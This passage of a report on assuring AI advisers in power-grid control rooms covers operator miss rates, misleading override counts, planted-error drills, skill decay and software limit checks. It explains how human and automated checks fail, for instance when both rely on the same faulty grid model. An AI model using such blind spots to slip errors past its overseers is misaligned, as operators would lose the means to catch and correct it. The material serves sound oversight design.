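SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing security information, report that the attack forced operators to switch to manual mode. CISA advises companies to practise response plans that assume the control system is working against safe operation. For the grid adviser, a drill could require the operator to stop one of its plans by telephoning staff who can work the switches by hand. If those staff need 40 minutes to reach the substation and the plan takes effect in ten, the operator can stop it only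 while the screens work, and the safety case should state that limit.

### The chance of missing an error when there is one

The test of understanding is the hardest to carry out, because harmful recommendations may be rare. The risk depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often the operator misses the error on those occasions:

*harmful plans carried out = number of plans × P(wrong) × P(missed, given wrong)*

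The last term can be far larger than the operator's average error rate. Suppose that the adviser makes 10,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong, and that the operator responds as follows:

| | Operator accepts | Operator refuses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good plans | 9,945 | 45 |
| Wrong plans | 5 | 5 |

The operator lets through five of the ten wrong plans, which at 20 recommendations a day means one harmful plan every 100 days. The operator's overall error rate is only 0.5%, or 50 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, mainly because the adviser is nearly always right. Applying that rate to the ten wrong plans would underestimate the number let through by a factor of a hundred, giving 0.05 instead of five, or one harmful plan in 27 years.

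The problem is worse when the operator and the adviser rely on the same data. Suppose that six of the ten errors are mistakes in the adviser's calculations, and that the other four arise because the grid model lists a disconnected line as in service, as MISO's did in 2003. If the operator's own screens use the same model, he may catch five of the six calculation errors but none of the four model errors, missing five in all. Training him to catch every calculation error would still leave four misses. Without that training, an independent source, such as a call to a neighbouring control room, would reduce his misses from five to three if it exposed half of the faulty line records.

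*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a human reviewer and a second AI model both rely on the same incorrect reference material. The second checker then adds little, like a second alarm connected to the same faulty sensor as the first.

Operators may do worse with the adviser than they did without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The test therefore has to measure how operators respond while wrong advice is on the screen.

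*Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates separately how often people accept correct and incorrect advice, counting only cases where their first decision differed from the AI's. This isolates the effect of the advice, but a safety case also needs to cover cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start, which tend to arise when both rely on the same data.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

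Many companies could easily count how often operators reject the software's advice. But the same override rate can describe a very good operator and a useless one. With ten wrong plans among 10,000, three operators might produce these results:

| Operator | Good plans refused | Wrong plans refused | Override rate | Share of wrong plans missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 0% |
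| B | 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 100% |
| C | 45 | 5 | 0.5% | 50% |

A manager who saw only the override rates could not tell A from B, and might think C was the most careful. A low rate could mean that the adviser is reliable, that the operator approves everything, or both.

*EduPanel* (2026), for example, planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with the ratings. The experts identified 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%), so counting revisions would have missed most of that ability.

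The number of recommendations that operators at Yokkaichi refused before the AI took direct control would be useful only with an independent judgement of which recommendations were bad. The same applies to any override figures New York's regulators might collect. A very high rate of refusals or overrides would still be a warning sign, because it would mean that either the adviser or the operators' trust in it had failed.

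### How many errors a test needs

If an operator misses a share *p* of errors, the chance of catching *n* in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Someone who misses 1 in 10 would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. This is why testing an alarm response takes 29 drills. Showing with the same 95% confidence that an operator misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes 299. These totals assume that the operator catches every error, and they rise to 46 and 473 if the operator misses one.

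Suppose again that the adviser makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, so that a real error occurs about every 50 days. The table compares waiting for real errors with planting false recommendations in 3% of cases:

| Miss rate to rule out | Catches needed without a miss | Time with real errors | Time with planted errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 4 years | 7 weeks |
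| 1 in 100 | 299 | 41 years | 16 months |

Even the four-year estimate is optimistic. It is for the control room as a whole, so testing five operators individually would take 20 years if they shared the work equally. Someone would also have to find the errors the operators missed, and engineers would probably replace the adviser before the test ended.

A pass should count only if the company planned the test in advance. An operator who misses 1 in 10 errors has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, but if he can take the test 20 times, he has a 62% chance of passing at least once. Even a good operator who misses only 1 in 20 will fail the test about three times out of four, so one miss should lead to more testing before anyone concludes that he is incompetent.

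### Drills with planted errors

Airports already test their security screeners with software that inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. The software records whether the screener notices, then reveals that the image was planted. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The software had inserted them into 2.9% of bags.

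Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to stop people the airport had covertly sent through with real prohibited items. This is good evidence that planted errors measure a useful skill. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images. A company that used its drill results as the rate at which operators catch real errors would probably overstate its safety case.

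Realism may partly explain the difference. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that removing the badly aligned images would raise the miss rate at the airport only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A planted switching plan could also look artificial, for instance if it involved a substation that the adviser normally never touches. Drills based on the adviser's real past mistakes would be harder to recognise.

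The frequency of the drills also affects the result, because people are more likely to miss something that rarely appears. With planted errors in 3% of recommendations, an operator would get wrong advice about 30 times as often as without the drills. This should make him more alert, which is a good reason to run them all year. But results from a month of intensive drills wouldn't show how he performs in the other eleven months.

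A plan with a planted error must never reach the grid. The software would have to block the plan even after the operator approved it, reveal the drill and then show the real recommendation. If the block failed, the plan could cause the kind of accident the drill is meant to prevent. A simulator avoids this danger, but the operator then knows he is being tested. A reasonable compromise would be to plant errors only in plans for the next day, when there is time for a second check, and to use the simulator for emergencies.

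The drills must include good recommendations too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that counts only catches rewards suspicion, and recommends including material that is surprising but true. Otherwise an operator could pass by refusing everything. A standard measure of the ability to tell good from bad is

*d′ = z(share of wrong plans refused) − z(share of good plans refused)*

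where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. An operator who refuses 90% of wrong plans and 5% of good ones scores 2.9. One who refuses 90% of wrong plans and half of the good ones scores only 1.3.

The measure separates skill from caution. Gan and Gan calculate that a person who catches 50% of errors while rejecting 5% of good work would catch 79% by rejecting 20%, without becoming more skilled. On the grid, that would mean refusing four good plans a day instead of one. The extra refusals could be worthwhile if each takes a few minutes, but not if each requires expensive redispatch.

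Companies also have to repeat the tests, because operators can lose skill as they rely on the adviser. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so the decline may have other causes. US nuclear regulations already require reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and to pass an operating test every year. A safety case for an AI adviser could set similar conditions and lapse if the operators did not meet them.

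### Putting the limits in software

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, look for assurance mainly in the software. They argue that an AI system needs more formal structure as it gains freedom to act. In their approach, engineers write explicit limits that every action must satisfy, test the system under worst-case conditions, monitor it in service, prepare a fallback and decide in advance who must deal with each kind of problem. On the grid, software could carry out any plan that kept every line within its rating after a single failure, and refer other plans to an operator. People would set the goals and handle the exceptions. Herrmann similarly argues that users should not have to monitor AI in detail or intervene routinely.

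A software check doesn't become less reliable through boredom, as a human one does. It can also act within seconds when operators have too little time to respond, as in Spain. Software is also much easier to test. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 3,000 tests, which a computer might complete overnight but a control room could never collect from one person.

The limits have this advantage only if they are in a separate program. Dai and colleagues point out that an instruction in an AI model's prompt is not an enforceable constraint, which is why the Greek grid assistant needed its governance layer. They argue for a design and report no trial in a control room, but the Greek prototype and the fixed rules around the AI at Yokkaichi use the same principle.

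A program that checks line limits can give the wrong result because the limits themselves may be wrong. In Ohio in 2003, the Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree while carrying 44% of its rated load, so a program that checked only the rating would have found no problem. For the Sammis–Star line, the result could have depended on whether the program used FirstEnergy's limit or PJM's lower one. A program with a wrong limit would repeat the mistake every time the same situation arose.

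Limits also depend on assumptions and measurements. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an automated car that must keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. To calculate that distance, engineers must assume how hard both cars can brake and how slippery the road is. Sensors may also be slow, noisy or worn, so engineers add a margin. A drone that can safely fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might stop at 12. A larger margin protects against more errors but sends more harmless cases to the operator, who may start approving them out of habit.

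The calculation for human operators also applies to software checks. The key figure is the chance that a check misses an error when there is one, which may be close to 100% if the check uses the same faulty grid model as the adviser. Testing the check on thousands of planted errors will not reveal this unless engineers plant some in the grid model itself.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest restricting what a system may do when part of it fails. For example, a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could continue at low speed. Similarly, grid software that cannot confirm whether a line is in service could stop acting and only give advice. This works when the software can detect unreliable data, but it cannot detect that a rating is outdated from the number alone.

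If the software carries out every plan that passes its checks, a wrong limit can cause harm without the operator seeing the plan. If he still has to approve each plan, he will see very few errors. Suppose the check blocks 19 of every 20 wrong plans. The operator would face a wrong plan about once every 1,000 days, and would need 79 years to see 29 of them. These would also be the errors the software missed, so his record on easier ones would be a poor guide to how well he catches them. His drills should therefore concentrate on plans that pass every software check but conflict with something he can check independently, such as a report from a crew beside the line.
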